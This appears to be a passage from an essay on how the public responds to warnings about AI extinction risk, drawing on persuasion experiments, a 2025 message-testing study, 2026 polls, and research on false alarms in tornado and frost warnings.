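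Speakers can overcome doubts about their honesty by arguing against their own interests. In an experiment that Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams published in 1966, students read an interview in which either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor argued that the courts should have more power or less power. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for less power, but when he argued for more, he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor, if not more so.

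This research was not about AI, and it applies only if the listener thinks the warning is bad for the company. Everyone understands that a criminal has nothing to gain from tougher courts, but people disagree about whether a developer gains from talk of extinction. One listener could therefore hear a speech by Amodei as an admission against the company's interest, while another could hear the same speech as an advertisement. By the same logic, Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence should be more convincing than Altman's proposal for an international forum.

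Researchers could test how the source of a warning affects public trust by giving several groups the same warning and telling each group that it came from a different person: a developer's chief executive, an employee who has resigned, an academic or an official. They would need to measure belief in the danger separately from trust in the company, because a warning from Sam Altman might well increase belief in the danger but reduce trust in OpenAI.

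### Catastrophe compared with jobs and children

Trippenbach and colleagues tested how the topic of a warning, rather than its source, affects how compelling people find it. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they showed 1,063 people in the United States 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Making people choose avoids a common problem with rating scales, on which respondents may give everything a high score.

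Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, which were also the most consistent. Messages about weapons did moderately well. Those about existential risk came last overall and were worst or second-worst for most groups of respondents. They did a little better among people aged 18 to 24, coming fourth.

The researchers have a stake in the subject. The project's partners, the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, wanted to know how to mobilise the public to demand regulation. They had already concluded from the June 2025 survey that jobs and children were the most promising themes, so the test confirmed what they expected. But they also take extinction seriously and write that early warnings about it moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want that theme to fail.

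Trippenbach and colleagues' test doesn't fully support their conclusion that existential risk is "not an effective theme". Participants chose the messages they found compelling, but even the least popular message could be more persuasive than no message. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found that headlines about existential risk did make readers more afraid of it. Trippenbach and colleagues also wanted to find messages that would lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative, but the test didn't measure whether people did either. In the project's focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

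The test took place almost a year before Coxon's post, which, according to Axios, led many members of Congress to call for regulation. Their response suggests that warnings of extinction can mobilise at least some people. The warnings may work better on politicians than on the public, or a researcher who gives up his shares may be more convincing than an anonymous message in a survey.

### Whether repeated warnings wear out

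People who hear the same alarm for years might stop believing it. Serazio points out that leading researchers and executives called for a pause in March 2023 in much the same language as Coxon used, so the public may have grown tired of such warnings.

Polls show no clear change in how many people fear that AI could threaten humanity. In a 2023 poll reported by Axios, three in four Democrats and Republicans thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, and in Quinnipiac's 2026 poll 73% of adults were concerned about a similar threat. The wording and samples differ, so a moderate change in either direction could have gone unnoticed. General worry about AI has risen in polls that repeated the same questions. The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life grew from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, according to Pew figures published by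 SSRS (2026). In a Fox News poll, 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, seven points more than two years earlier. But these questions cover AI in general, and people had also begun to worry about jobs, deepfakes and data centres.

The effect of the September 2026 warnings is also uncertain. The share who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was bad for society rose from 36% in August to 39%, but NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Poll* gives a margin of error of three points, so the rise could be due to chance. Quinnipiac found little change since March in the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In February, 63% told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, and in late September, 64% told AP-NORC that it was developing too fast. These two figures can't show whether opinion changed, because 16% of Pew's respondents were unsure, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC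 poll chose an answer. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), however, reported growing concern in mid-September.

There is good evidence from other fields that false alarms do damage. In a 2009 study of American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths, presumably because fewer people took shelter.

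Tornado warnings are a poor comparison for extinction warnings, though. Residents learn within an hour or so whether a tornado came, and can keep count of how often the warnings are right. Nobody would survive to see an extinction warning confirmed, and a few uneventful years are only weak evidence against one. Hubinger's estimate, rounded down to a 10% chance of extinction within a decade, is about 1% a year if spread evenly, so any given year will probably be uneventful even if he is right. Someone who starts out thinking it equally likely that his estimate is correct and that there is no danger at all should lower her confidence in the estimate only from 50% to 49% after three uneventful years.

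People don't usually reason carefully about warnings, but giving them a probability may help. In an experiment that Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn published in 2015, participants used a computer's advice to decide whether to salt a town's roads before a possible frost. A high rate of false alarms made their decisions worse. Adding the probability of freezing temperatures improved their decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice. The forecasters had reliable probabilities, whereas experts disagree enormously about the chance of an AI catastrophe.

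The Hugging Face break-in, two months before the September polls, also gave the warnings some visible confirmation. Anyone who had stopped listening had a new reason to start again, so those polls can't show how long people would have kept believing the warnings without it.
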